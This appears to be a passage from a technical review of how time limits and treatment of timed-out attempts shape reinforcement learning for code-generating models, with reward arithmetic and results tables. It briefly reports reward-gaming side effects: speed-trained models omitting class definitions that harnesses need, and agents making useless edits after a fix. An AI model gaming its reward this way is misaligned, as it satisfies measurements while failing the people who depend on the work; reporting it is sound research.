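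Even a tiny penalty can have this effect in group-relative training. Suppose all eight attempts fail, four with a wrong answer that scores 0 and four with a timeout that scores −0.01. The mean is −0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the wrong answers get an advantage of about +1 and the timeouts about −1. Training then reinforces wrong answers as strongly as it would reinforce correct programs in a group where half were correct. If one attempt were correct, the penalty would hardly matter, because wrong answers would get −0.36 and timeouts −0.39.

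Dividing by the standard deviation causes this jump. *GradAlign* gives a counterexample with three actions and two attempts per group. In a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. With more than two reward levels, this can change the average direction in which training moves the model. Rewards of only 0 and 1 avoid this problem, which is a reason to be cautious about adding a separate penalty for timeouts.

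These calculations show the direction of each bias but not its size over a full training run. The size depends on how often the model produces slow solutions and how easily it can switch to faster ones. Researchers have tested the predictions by training models with different speed requirements and different treatments of unfinished attempts.

### When speed is part of the task

In many tasks, the time limit is meant to separate good methods from bad ones. Organisers of programming contests choose large inputs for this purpose. Comparing every pair among a million numbers takes about 10<sup>12</sup> steps, while sorting them takes about 20 million. A slow program may give the right answer on every small input and still fail the contest's task, so a reward of 0 is appropriate. The same applies to software that has to respond while a user waits.

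Elsewhere, the limit exists only to protect the machine. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, for example, uses an adaptive limit to avoid cutting off correct but slow programs. Any remaining preference for speed is a side effect. Developers can reduce it with a longer limit, but programs that never stop will then run longer before they are cut off.

If speed is a goal, the reward can measure it separately. Chambon and colleagues train models to write fast code using three separate signals from each run: whether the program is correct, whether it meets a firm speed requirement, and how fast it is. They also distinguish between applying the speed requirement while a program runs and applying it afterwards. If the harness stops a program early, there is no output to compare with the right answer. If the harness lets it finish, it can record that the program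 was correct but too slow, and the developers can decide how much correctness and speed should each count.

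## Measurements of what timed-out programs would have done

How much a time limit distorts training depends on how many of the stopped programs were correct. The most direct way to find out is to rerun them with more time, as Zheng and colleagues did with 2,187 programs that had failed by hitting a resource limit. About 30% passed every test, but more than half still hadn't finished after a hundred times the original limit.

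### A hundred times the original limit

The programs came from 18 versions of one model, six for each of three settings. In pure reasoning, the model thinks and then writes a program. In tool use, it can also run Python code up to six times along the way. In agentic coding, it works in a terminal for up to 72 turns. The six versions in each setting differed in the size of the test inputs used in training.

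The harness reran each stopped program with 100 times the original time limit. A ten-second limit, for example, would become nearly 17 minutes. Zheng and colleagues report percentages for each version separately. The table converts these to numbers of programs and adds up the six versions in each setting.

| Result with 100 times the time | Pure reasoning | Tool use | Agentic coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
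| Passed every test | 316 (37%) | 164 (23%) | 172 (28%) | 652 (30%) |
| Gave a wrong answer | 28 (3%) | 35 (5%) | 23 (4%) | 86 (4%) |
| Ran out of memory | 62 (7%) | 73 (10%) | 52 (8%) | 187 (9%) |
| Ran out of time again | 418 (48%) | 402 (57%) | 341 (55%) | 1,161 (53%) |
| Other | 39 (5%) | 28 (4%) | 34 (5%) | 101 (5%) |
| Total | 863 | 702 | 622 | 2,187 |

The share that passed ranged from 16% to 40% across versions. One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the lower end as 27%, but the detailed results and the main text support 16%. Each version contributed only 69 to 167 programs, so chance explains some of this variation, but probably not the whole gap between pure reasoning and tool use. The tool-use models had learned to test their programs on large inputs before submitting them, so they may already have fixed the ones that were only slightly too slow.

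Raising the time limit a hundredfold helps some programs much more than others. If a program compares every pair of items, it can handle ten times as many items. If it compares every group of three, it can handle about 4.6 times as many. If it tries every possible selection, its running time doubles with each extra item, so it can handle only six more. A correct program of this kind that can handle at most 25 items within the original limit would still time out on a test with 40.

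The 1,161 programs that timed out again may be correct but very slow, or they may contain a bug or an endless loop. The 86 wrong answers are a minimum for the number of hidden bugs, because an unfinished program has no final answer to check.

### Memory failures recorded as timeouts

Between 5% and 14% of the programs ran out of memory in the second run. Suppose a program adds 50 MB to a table every second and has a memory limit of 1 GB. With a time limit of ten seconds, the harness stops it at 500 MB and records a timeout. With a time limit of 1,000 seconds, the program reaches its memory limit after 20 seconds. Zheng and colleagues found programs like this that built large lookup tables or stored entire search trees.

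The true share of hidden memory failures would be higher if some of the unfinished programs also ran out of memory later, and lower if some programs had already hit the memory limit in the first run. The second case is possible because the paper describes the same set of programs both as timeouts and as resource-limit failures, and the latter label also covers memory failures.

A model given the timeout label may try to speed up the program by storing results instead of recomputing them. This uses more memory, so a program that would have run out of memory after the time limit could now run out before it. A harness can reduce this risk by reporting peak memory use with each timeout, although the program in the example had used only half its memory allowance when it was stopped.

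### A model's verdict on the unresolved programs

After the second run, 1,449 programs had neither passed every test nor given a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether each program's logic was correct but slow or had a bug. It did this several times per program, and the researchers took the majority verdict and reviewed disagreements by hand.

Together, the second run and the judge relabelled 379 programs, or 17% of the total, from resource-limit failure to correctness failure. The share ranged from 5% to 32% depending on the version. Since 86 of these programs had given wrong answers in the second run, the judge found bugs in about 293 of the 1,449 unresolved programs, or 20%. No program was relabelled as a success, because even those that passed every test had exceeded the original limit.

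The estimated share of stopped programs that were merely slow depends heavily on this judge. It is 30% based on execution alone, and 83% if the judge was right about all the others.

The higher figure is plausible because 88% of the 738 programs that either passed or gave a wrong answer in the second run were correct, close to the 80% the judge accepted among the rest. But programs that finish may be simpler than those that don't, and a bug that shows up only on large inputs is hard to find by reading. These programs had also passed the smaller tests, so their most obvious bugs were probably already gone. The judge's verdicts also varied widely, from a bug in about one of 103 unresolved programs from one tool-use version to bugs in 30 of 90 from one agentic version.

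Other evidence suggests caution about such judges. Chambon and colleagues asked a different model, GPT-OSS 120B, which of two correct programs was faster. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Finding a bug is a different task, but both require working out what a program does without running it.

### The same code on busy and isolated machines

A second run is informative only if the machine measures time consistently. In the comparison by Chambon and colleagues, the speed ranking of unchanged programs moved by 41.2 percentage points on average on busy training machines. On isolated machines, repeated measurements moved a program's score by about 3 points, while strong and weak solutions differed by 47 points on average. The disturbance on the busy machines was thus almost as large as the difference between strong and weak solutions.

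The researchers tried to convert times from the training machines into times on the isolated ones, using 36,660 pairs of measurements. Every formula they fitted had a negative *R*² on data not used for fitting, which means it predicted worse than always guessing the average. This is probably because the delay depends on what else the machine is doing at that moment. If a program takes 0.1 seconds in one run and 0.3 in the next, neither measurement alone is enough to work out how much of the time was delay.

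The speed of the isolated service also drifted, so isolation didn't remove every problem. The researchers compared stored timings with new ones using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they match exactly. The correlation was 0.54 before they corrected for drift and 0.96 afterwards.

The correction rescales the times and adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose program A takes 1.0 seconds on Monday. On Tuesday the service is 50% slower, and program B, which would have taken 0.8 seconds on Monday, takes 1.2. The raw times make A look faster, but dividing Tuesday's times by 1.5 puts the programs in the right order. Applying the same correction to both days would still leave A looking faster, so the correction has to change with the state of the service.

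Longer tests also reduce the relative effect of delays. A 50-millisecond delay adds 57% to the running time of the average original test (0.088 seconds), but only 15% to that of the average larger test the researchers generated to measure speed (0.334 seconds).

Timeouts also varied between runs. The researchers added new tests to 257 problems and measured what share of known correct human solutions passed. Extra tests cannot raise this share, because a solution still has to pass the old ones, but it rose on two problems. The researchers attribute this to random variation in timeouts when they ran the solutions again.

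The new tests also caused timeouts in correct programs on a much larger scale. On one problem, all 17 human solutions passed the original tests, but only two passed the new ones, mainly because the new inputs were too large. The researchers therefore discard a correctness test if more than 20% of the correct solutions time out on it, up to a maximum number of tests per problem. For speed tests, they accept timeouts in up to 90% of correct solutions, because these tests can still separate the fastest solutions from the rest.

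### Simulated time

Measurement noise can also make unchanged code look faster. Chambon and colleagues cite a result from PIE, a 2024 collection of slow C++ programs paired with faster versions. There, identical code appeared to run up to 1.91 times as fast in one measurement as in another. A model rewarded for such a speed-up would be learning from random variation.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by measuring time in a simulator. They train a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite programs from PIE so that they run faster. The simulator, gem5, runs each program on a modelled processor and counts the clock ticks it would need. The count is the same on every machine, however busy the machine is. A correct rewrite earns the following reward:

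reward = ticks for the original program / ticks for the rewrite

An exact copy of the original always scores 1, and a rewrite that uses a third of the ticks scores 3. A rewrite that fails any test scores 0.

The harness also stops any rewrite that uses more than three times the original program's ticks and gives it a reward of 0. The reward for a correct rewrite therefore drops from about 0.33 to 0 at the limit. The tick count is repeatable, so a rewrite can't exceed the limit just because the machine is busy.

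Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that evaluating the rewrites in simulation takes more computing than generating them, though they don't give a figure. Each training step produces 1,024 rewrites, 16 for each of 64 programs. To save time, they compile identical rewrites only once per step, run tests in parallel and measure speed on only the largest test for each problem. The threefold limit is also meant to save time. They removed tests on which the original program needs more than 14 billion ticks, so the method leaves out the longest computations.

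The repeatable tick counts are also specific to the modelled processor. For example, a rewritten program that uses that processor's memory better may show a smaller speedup on a real machine with a different design.

### Timeout rates in published logs

Few studies report how often generated programs time out. Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) give one of the more detailed accounts in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to write programs that select the most valuable set of items under several rules. Some items exclude each other, some require others, and pairs of items can add or subtract value. Each program had five seconds to run.

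Of 3,000 programs from three training runs, 65 (2.2%) timed out. All 65 were working on problems in the largest tenth, both by number of items and by number of interactions between them, so the timeout rate was about 22% in that tenth and zero elsewhere. The problems with timeouts had 74 items on average, compared with 23 for the others. A busy machine alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

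One of the published programs suggests a possible cause. It first draws random selections until one satisfies all the rules:

```python
while not is_feasible(initial_selection):
    initial_selection = random.sample(...)
```

This loop has no limit on the number of tries. The program needs about a thousand tries on average if one random selection in a thousand satisfies the rules, but it could run for hours if only one in a billion does. The program's main loop always runs about 1,380 times, because it starts at 1,000, reduces that value by 0.5% on each pass and stops at 1.

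Massoudi and colleagues don't attribute the timeouts to a particular loop, because their records contain no results from the stopped programs. If random tries caused the timeouts, a second run might not establish that either, because the same program could finish quickly in one run and time out in the next.

The table compares these rates with others from the same study and from Zheng and colleagues' evaluation on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks.

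| Source | Model | Limit | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massoudi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B after training | 5 s | Timeouts among 3,000 programs, one per problem | 2.2% |
| Massoudi and colleagues | Same model, trained with a much shorter prompt | 5 s | Timeouts, one program per problem | 0.4% |
| Massoudi and colleagues | Same model before training | 5 s | Timeouts after choosing the best of 64 programs per problem | 0% |
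| Massoudi and colleagues | Same model before training | 5 s | Timeouts of the best single program when reused on 1,000 problems | 1.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | CWM 32B, trained with all tests | Time and memory, no values given | Resource-limit failures among all programs | 8.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | CWM 32B, trained with small tests only | Time and memory, no values given | Resource-limit failures among all programs | 17.3% |

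Averaging these rates or ranking the models by them would be a mistake. The 0% for the untrained model, for instance, describes only the programs that remained after selection. If each of its programs had a 50% chance of timing out, independently of the others, the chance that all 64 would time out on a problem would be 0.5<sup>64</sup>, or about one in 18 quintillion. The programs left after selection would then include almost no timeouts, even though half of all the programs had timed out.

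A low timeout rate can also result from other failures, because a program that crashes before the time limit can't time out. The model trained with the shorter prompt had the lowest timeout rate of the trained versions, but 29.8% of its programs produced runtime errors.

The rates also depend on the size of the problems. If all the problems in the study by Massoudi and colleagues had been as large as the largest tenth, the overall rate might have been about 22% instead of 2.2%, with the same model and limit.

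Finally, researchers group failures differently. The rates from Zheng and colleagues include memory failures, while Massoudi and colleagues have no separate category for them. Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that 74.4% of their model's rewrites were incorrect before training. This figure may include some correct programs that were too slow, because a rewrite that exceeds the tick limit also earns 0.

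## Training experiments with stricter and looser demands on speed

Researchers train copies of one model under different demands on speed and compare the programs the copies write. This shows what a model learns from having programs rejected by a time limit, whereas rerunning stopped programs shows only what the limit rejects.

How fast a program must be depends on both the time limit and the size of the test inputs. Suppose a Python program compares every pair of numbers in a list, makes ten million comparisons per second and has a limit of ten seconds. It takes about 0.05 seconds on a list of 1,000 numbers and about 500 seconds on a list of 100,000. The program gets the full reward if all the tests are small, but times out and gets no reward if one is large.

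### Six copies of a model with different tests

The timed-out programs that Zheng and colleagues reran came from an experiment of this kind. In each setting, six copies of a model started from the same point and trained on the same tasks, with only the limit on test input length differing. Five copies earned a reward of 1 for passing every test with an input shorter than their cut-off, which was 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million characters respectively. The sixth had to pass every test, regardless of input length. The researchers then tested all six copies on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, using the full set of tests.

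A program that passes every test earns the full reward under all six rules, so even the strictest rule never penalizes a program that is both correct and fast. Yet training with the strictest rule replaced one kind of failure with another and did not produce the best model. The table gives results for CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, in the pure-reasoning setting. Each figure is the average of three training runs after 6,000 steps, with the standard deviation between runs.

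| Tests that set the reward | Resource-limit failures | Correctness failures | Correct programs and format errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 45.2% |
| All tests | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 | 42.3% |

The strict reward halved the resource-limit failures but raised correctness failures by more than eleven percentage points. The last column, the share left after both kinds of failure, differs by less than the standard deviation of the correctness failures. Zheng and colleagues report that the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly the same across all six copies. Over easy, medium and hard problems together, the share solved was 61.7% with the small tests and 61.6% with all the tests.

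The trade-off fits the earlier calculation with a simple, slow method and a complicated, fast one. It appears near the limit of what a model can solve. CWM showed it only on hard problems, while a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, already showed it on medium ones. CWM also showed it in the tool-use and agentic-coding settings.

The six copies were still close together after 400 training steps. By step 3,600, they had spread out in the order of their cut-offs, and the gaps later widened. Correctness failures also replaced resource-limit failures on individual problems. When the copy trained on the smallest tests exceeded a resource limit, the copy trained on all tests had a correctness failure on the same problem 43.7% of the time.

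In one hard problem, horizontal bars fall through a grid one row at a time, and the program must report where each bar stops. The model copy trained on the smallest tests solved it in all five attempts. In the attempt printed in the paper, it first tried to calculate each final position directly, got wrong answers on the example, and then simulated the fall step by step. The copy trained on all tests gave a wrong answer in all five attempts. Its printed attempt began with a segment tree, a data structure for fast operations on ranges, and processed the bars in reverse order.

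The number of tests matters less than their size. CodeContests, an older collection of problems, has more tests than the collection used in the sweep, but few with large inputs. After training on CodeContests, 28.9% of the hard attempts failed by hitting a resource limit, compared with 15.8% after training on the sweep's collection. The collections may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the sweep.

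Partial credit did not remove the trade-off. Zheng and colleagues tried a reward that averages the six all-or-nothing rewards, giving a program one sixth of a point for each of the six rules it satisfies. For example, a program that passes all tests up to 10,000 characters but fails a longer one earns 3/6. The resulting model solved no more problems than models trained with the all-or-nothing rewards and had the same mix of failures. A smoother reward, based on the size of the first failed test, did slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the form of the reward matters little as long as it contains no information about why a program failed.

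The sweep covers only programming contests. Its stricter rewards also depended on more than speed, because a large input can expose an ordinary bug, such as a function that calls itself too many times and crashes.

### Faster programs without further training

A developer who wants a different balance between slow programs and wrong ones may not need to train another model. Zheng and colleagues combined the parameters of a copy trained on small tests with those of a copy trained on all tests:

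new parameters = (1 − *α*) × loose parameters + *α* × strict parameters

Setting *α* to 0 gives the loosely trained copy, and setting it to 1 gives the strictly trained one. Values between 0 and 1 give a mixture of the two. Values above 1 continue past the strict copy in the same direction, which the researchers call extrapolation. For example, a parameter that is 0.50 in the loose copy and 0.52 in the strict copy becomes 0.54 at *α* = 2.

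The mixtures reproduced the trade-off that had otherwise required six training runs. Extrapolation extended the trade-off, producing fewer resource-limit failures and more correctness failures than any trained copy. The share of solved problems hardly changed between *α* = −0.5 and *α* = 1.5. It fell outside that range, mainly because the models reached the length limit before finishing their answers. The usable range was narrower for the 7-billion-parameter model.

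The researchers compared the speed of programs written by the strict copy and the extrapolated model (*α* = 2), using only problems that both had solved. On these 141 medium and hard problems, the extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27).

On problems where the strict copy's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's program was faster 71% of the time, by a factor of 1.30 on average. Selection may explain part of this larger gain, because choosing problems on which one model's program happened to be slow makes the other model's programs look faster, even if the two models are equally good.

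Although the solve rate stayed stable across the values of *α*, the models solved substantially different problems. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were always solvable, 28.5% never, and 47.2% only at some values. The best single model solved 66 of the 123 hard problems, while a pool of models at different values solved 88. Part of that gain comes from the pool's larger number of attempts. When the researchers gave both the same total of 250 attempts per problem, the best pool, which they had chosen using the same problems, improved the solve rate by 3.3%.

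### Making speed an explicit goal

In the sweep, the preference for speed came from the tests that a program had to pass. Chambon and colleagues instead made speed a separate goal, so they could choose how much speed to demand. They measured the share of programs that were correct, and the share that were both correct and among the fastest 50% or 30% when ranked with human solutions to the same problem.

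The simplest approach, rewarding correct programs more the faster they run, hardly worked. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters after 10,000 training steps.

| Tests and reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, correctness only | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Original tests, running time added | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
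| Added tests, correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Added tests, running time added | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Added tests, reward for correct programs in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

On the original tests, most programs finish too quickly for their running times to be informative. On the added tests, which include larger inputs, the running-time reward raised the share of programs in the fastest half by about one percentage point and lowered the share of correct programs by almost four percentage points.

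The version in the last row tests correctness and speed separately. A program must pass every correctness test. The speed tests have larger inputs, and a wrong answer on one of them counts as an error, but a timeout does not. The harness ranks the program's running time on each speed test among the times of correct human solutions and averages the ranks. The program earns the reward only if this average puts it in the fastest 30%. Ranking makes speed comparable across tasks, since half a second may be slow for one problem and fast for another.

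This reward treats a correct but slow program the same as a wrong one, as a strict time limit does. On the same tests, the model still wrote almost as many correct programs as it did under the correctness-only reward. The 0.7-point difference is within the variation between training runs, for which the paper gives a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points.

Other ways of combining the goals did worse. When the researchers added a speed reward to a correctness reward, an incorrect program could still earn a reward for being fast, and the share of correct programs fell to 35.8%. With a reward for speed alone, the model stopped writing correct programs. A reward that rose smoothly with the speed of correct programs kept correctness at 47.6%, but put only 24.3% in the fastest half. The researchers think a single threshold filters out small timing errors that a smooth reward passes on to the model.

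Chambon and colleagues also trained models with ordinary time limits on the speed tests. With a two-second limit, 22.1% of programs were correct and in the fastest half, only slightly more than when training did not reward speed. With a half-second limit, 29.4% were. The shorter limit did not visibly reduce correctness, which was 46.6% with the two-second limit and 47.3% with the half-second limit.

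Test size had a similar effect. When the reward used only speed tests that human solutions finished in less than 0.1 seconds on average, 20.2% of programs were correct and in the fastest half. Including tests of up to two seconds raised this to 29.2%. The time limit may have changed along with the selection of tests, so test size may not explain the whole difference. Together, the results support the calculation with pairs of numbers, in which a large test did little to favor faster programs under a generous limit, and neither did a short limit on a test that every program finished at once.

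Too much pressure for speed does reduce correctness. In another version, each test had its own time limit, based on the running times of the faster human solutions. After 5,000 steps, 31% to 36% of programs were correct, compared with 41% to 43% under two other speed-based rewards. The researchers stopped the runs with per-test limits early because in too many groups all attempts earned the same reward.

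### Larger models and a harder benchmark

The ranking reward also worked on larger models. Compared with ordinary training on the original tests, it raised the share of CWM's programs that were correct and in the fastest half from 30.7% to 50.4%, and the share in the fastest 30% from 13.7% to 30.9%. The share of correct programs was nearly the same, at 69.8% with ordinary training and 70.2% with the ranking reward.

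For Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the measured effect on correctness depends more on the baseline. The ranking reward raised the share of programs in the fastest half from 21.1% to 39.6% and correctness from 54.8% to 55.7%. But a correctness-only reward with the added tests had reached 60.0% correct, so the demand for speed lowered correctness by about four points. Giving partial credit to correct but slow programs kept correctness at 59.3% and still put 37.6% in the fastest half.

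Training with the ranking reward made this model's programs faster, but training for correctness alone did not. When only correctness was rewarded, the share of correct programs rose from 49.2% to 54.8% between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while the share that were both correct and in the fastest half fell slightly, from 22.2% to 21.1%. With the ranking reward, the share that were both correct and in the fastest half rose from 23.4% to 39.6% over the same period.

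The trade-off from the sweep reappeared on LiveCodeBench, whose hard problems are more difficult than those in the researchers' own collection. The researchers removed the time limits, so slow programs could still count as correct. CWM solved 29.8% of the hard problems in a single attempt after ordinary training and 25.8% after training with the ranking reward. Most of the drop had already appeared after correctness-only training with the added tests, which gave 26.9%. With ten attempts per problem, a version trained to reach the fastest half solved 44.7% of the hard problems, the same share as the ordinary model, which suggests that it could still find the solutions but less reliably.

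Many of the gains in speed came from small changes. The researchers compared the fastest correct programs from CWM with and without the ranking reward on their own problems, and the model trained for speed won 200 of 224 comparisons. Another model classified 174 of the pairs. By its classification, the model trained for speed won 47% of them through faster reading and printing of data and 34% through details such as tighter loops. In 13%, its program also scaled better to large inputs. The training also led the models to leave out class definitions that some harnesses need to call a program, because the definitions take a little time.

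Four researchers worked on both the sweep and the ranking experiments, and both projects used CWM, so their results do not independently confirm each other. *Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a conference abstract, appears to describe the ranking project again, so it should not count as a further study. It reports a rise from 18.1% to 27.7% for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters under a similar reward.

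### Speed relative to a slow and a fast solution

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, tested a different speed reward on tasks closer to systems programming, such as decoding data and adding up numbers in parallel. Each task includes a working but slow program, the baseline, and a fast program by an expert. The main part of the reward is the share of the gap between them that a correct program closes:

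share of gap closed = (baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − expert's time)

The result stays between 0 and 1. A program earns another 0.16 if it is faster than the baseline and another 0.10 if it is at least as fast as the expert's. If the baseline takes ten seconds and the expert's program takes two, a correct program that takes four seconds closes 6/8 of the gap and earns 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91.

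A correct program scores at least 0.15, however slow it is. A program that runs but gives a wrong answer scores 0.10, one that compiles but fails to run scores 0.05, one that doesn't compile scores 0, and an answer without a usable program scores −0.05. The scheme has no separate score for timeouts.

Whether training encourages slow correct programs depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct but slower than the baseline, earning a reward of 0.15 each, and the other four give wrong answers, earning 0.10 each. The usual formula gives the slow correct programs an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If two of the slow programs were fast enough to earn 0.91, the advantages would be +1.73 for the fast programs, −0.48 for the slow correct ones and −0.62 for the wrong ones. Training therefore encourages slow solutions until the model finds fast ones,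 and then discourages them a little less than wrong answers.

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with this reward and with two simpler ones, and then tested each version on 306 new tasks.

| Training reward | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline | Correct but no faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 153 | 97 | 56 (36.6% of correct programs) |
| Running time only | 116 | 97 | 19 (16.4%) |
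| RLPF | 167 | 142 | 25 (15.0%) |

The improvement in speed is much clearer than the improvement in correctness. The RLPF model's program beat the baseline's speed on 58 tasks where the correctness-only model's did not, and the reverse was true on 13. The RLPF model also solved 34 tasks that the correctness-only model failed, but failed 20 that the correctness-only model solved. If the two models were equally good and the tasks independent, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Many of the tasks are variants of one another, so chance is a more plausible explanation than the 8% suggests.

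Each version had only one training run, and one result suggests that runs vary a lot. Removing the bonus of 0.10 for matching the expert lowered the share of correct programs from 54.6% to 39.9%. Removing the separate levels for failed programs, which should matter far more for correctness, lowered it about as much, to 39.5%. Jing and colleagues say their results don't establish that each part of the reward is necessary.

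The preference for speed carried over only weakly to other problems. On the problems in a separate collection that both models solved, the trained model's programs were 3.9% faster on average than the original model's.

### Correct programs that fail and faulty programs that pass

A test can mislead training by failing a correct program or by passing one it should reject. To study both kinds of error, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, trained models on programming problems with carefully checked tests, then repeated the training with flawed problems mixed in.

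To make some correct programs fail, the researchers added problems whose tests they could not verify or whose official solutions failed the tests. The model's accuracy on new problems stopped improving early, at a lower level than with clean tests. The researchers suggest that the model stopped using correct methods after the faulty tests rejected them, and then lacked those methods on similar problems.

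A time limit too short for a correct method could do the same damage, since it fails that method every time. Random false timeouts might be less harmful because the same method would pass on other occasions. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, bad tests, not timeouts, caused programs to be wrongly failed, so it supports this comparison only indirectly.

The researchers added problems with weak tests so that some faulty programs would pass. Accuracy then fell suddenly about halfway through training. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force programs that are too slow for large inputs. They don't report how many of the later failures were wrong answers and how many were timeouts, so the brute-force explanation is a guess. The added problems may also have differed from the original ones in other ways besides their tests.

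*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls correct but inefficient programs that weak tests accept "slow positives", as distinct from false positives, which are wrong programs that pass. The Themis system uses a language model to write programs that generate ordinary, unusual and difficult test inputs for a problem.

Replacing the original training tests with tests from Themis raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 from 18.7% to 20.1%. On another collection of problems, the share rose from 17.5% to 19.4%.

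Neither comparison isolates the effect of slow positives, because Themis replaces the whole set of tests. The gain could come from larger inputs that reject slow programs or from unusual cases that reject wrong ones. About 40% of the problems in the first collection originally had five tests or fewer, so wrong programs could easily have passed. Ye and colleagues measure how many faulty programs their tests catch, but don't report slow and wrong programs separately.

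Chambon and colleagues compared two-second and half-second limits, which comes closer to isolating programs that pass but run slowly. A program that gives a wrong answer fails under both limits, so the shorter limit changes the verdict only for programs that pass within two seconds but need more than half a second.

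## Training experiments on punishing, retrying or discarding attempts that were cut off

Developers can also keep a limit fixed and change how training treats the attempts that hit it. Most experiments on this train agents, whose attempts are long series of commands and edits. The limit may be on time, turns (each is one action by the model and the reply to it) or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

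The simplest way to handle an attempt that was cut off is to give it a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. The user gets nothing from an unfinished attempt, and the harness doesn't have to determine why it ran over. Some developers score certain failures below 0, because a model that starts repeating itself wastes resources without making a real attempt, and they want that to score worse than trying and failing. Masking excludes the attempt from the training update. This avoids penalizing the model when the cause of the cutoff is unknown, as it often is, and may have been a slow machine. It also avoids discouraging every step of an attempt in which, for example, 95 of 100 steps were sensible. Running the attempt or its tests again takes time, but only this can produce a missing pass-or-fail result.

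### DeepSWE and SWE-Master

The best-known argument for masking comes from Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a report on an agent that repairs software projects. Together AI and the research team Agentica trained the agent from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone, on about 4,500 tasks with eight attempts each. They masked every attempt that reached 20 minutes or the maximum number of steps or length of text. Over 200 training steps, the share of problems the agent solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 taken from real software projects, rose from 23% to 42%.

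To test masking, the team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, with and without it, and found that masking prevented or delayed a collapse of the reward. The team's explanation is that an agent may fix the problem in its first ten steps without noticing, then edit random files until it hits a limit. If the tests still pass, the reward reinforces the useless edits along with the fix, so masking removed undeserved rewards as well as penalties.

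Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, report the opposite result for an agent that does the same kind of work. When they masked attempts as DeepSWE did, the reward kept falling until training collapsed. Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had first learned to imitate successful attempts by two stronger models. During reinforcement learning, each attempt was limited to 90 minutes, 150 turns and 108,000 tokens.

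A reward of 0 for unfinished attempts had also failed. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens, often because the agent kept writing and changing its own tests instead of submitting. When the researchers tested the code these attempts left, 24.3% had solved the task. In a training step with 128 attempts, about 26 would hit a limit, and about six of those would get 0 for a working solution. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

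Song and colleagues then made the harness submit whatever code existed when an attempt reached a limit. They used this reward:

- If the agent submitted its work, the reward was 1 when all tests passed and 0 otherwise.
- If the attempt reached a time, turn or token limit, the reward was half the test result, so 0.5 or 0.
- If the container failed to start, they masked the attempt.

With this reward, training stayed stable. The share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved rose from 57.8% before reinforcement learning to 61.4% afterwards.

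Half credit for cut-off work still gives the agent a reason to submit before it hits a limit. Suppose a fix has a 60% chance of being right, and more testing would raise that to 70% but bring a 20% risk of hitting a limit. The expected reward is 0.6 for submitting now and 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.63 for continuing, so more testing is worthwhile. Continuing would yield only 0.56 if cut-off work earned nothing, or if it earned half credit but the risk of hitting a limit were 40%. In either case, the agent should submit now.

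The half reward didn't make the agent finish quickly. After training, its attempts on the benchmark most often took between 120 and 140 of the 150 turns, while the model it started from tended to submit earlier. The trained agent took this long even though the harness showed it the number of turns remaining after every turn.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

| | DeepSWE | SWE-Master |
|---|---|---|
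| Model before reinforcement learning | Qwen3, without imitation training | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after imitation training |
| Training tasks | R2E-Gym | A mixture that includes R2E-Gym |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 4 |
| Time limit per attempt | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Alternative to masking | Normal rewards for unfinished attempts | Forced submission with half the reward |
| Result with masking | Steadier training | Collapse |

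The learning algorithm is an unlikely cause, because the two projects use nearly the same one. Both subtract the average reward of the other attempts in the group and skip the usual division by the standard deviation.

Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting model and the tasks. They consider R2E-Gym, the collection of repair tasks behind DeepSWE, simpler than their own mixture. Some of Together AI's unsuccessful experiments fit this explanation. The team tried reinforcement learning on four models that had been trained to imitate another company's agent, and none improved after 100 iterations. Training on two other task collections also brought little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed. But the team doesn't link these results to masking in its report.

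The projects also disagree about agents that produce a working fix but don't submit it. Together AI considers the fix an accident that training shouldn't reinforce, whereas Song and colleagues think the agent has succeeded but lacks the confidence to stop. Both could be right about their own models, since an agent without imitation training may find a fix by chance, while one trained to copy long, careful attempts may find it deliberately and then test it too much.

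The table shows how much this choice affects each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. The example group has four attempts: one submits a correct fix, one submits a wrong fix, one hits a limit with a correct fix in place, and one hits a limit with a wrong fix in place.

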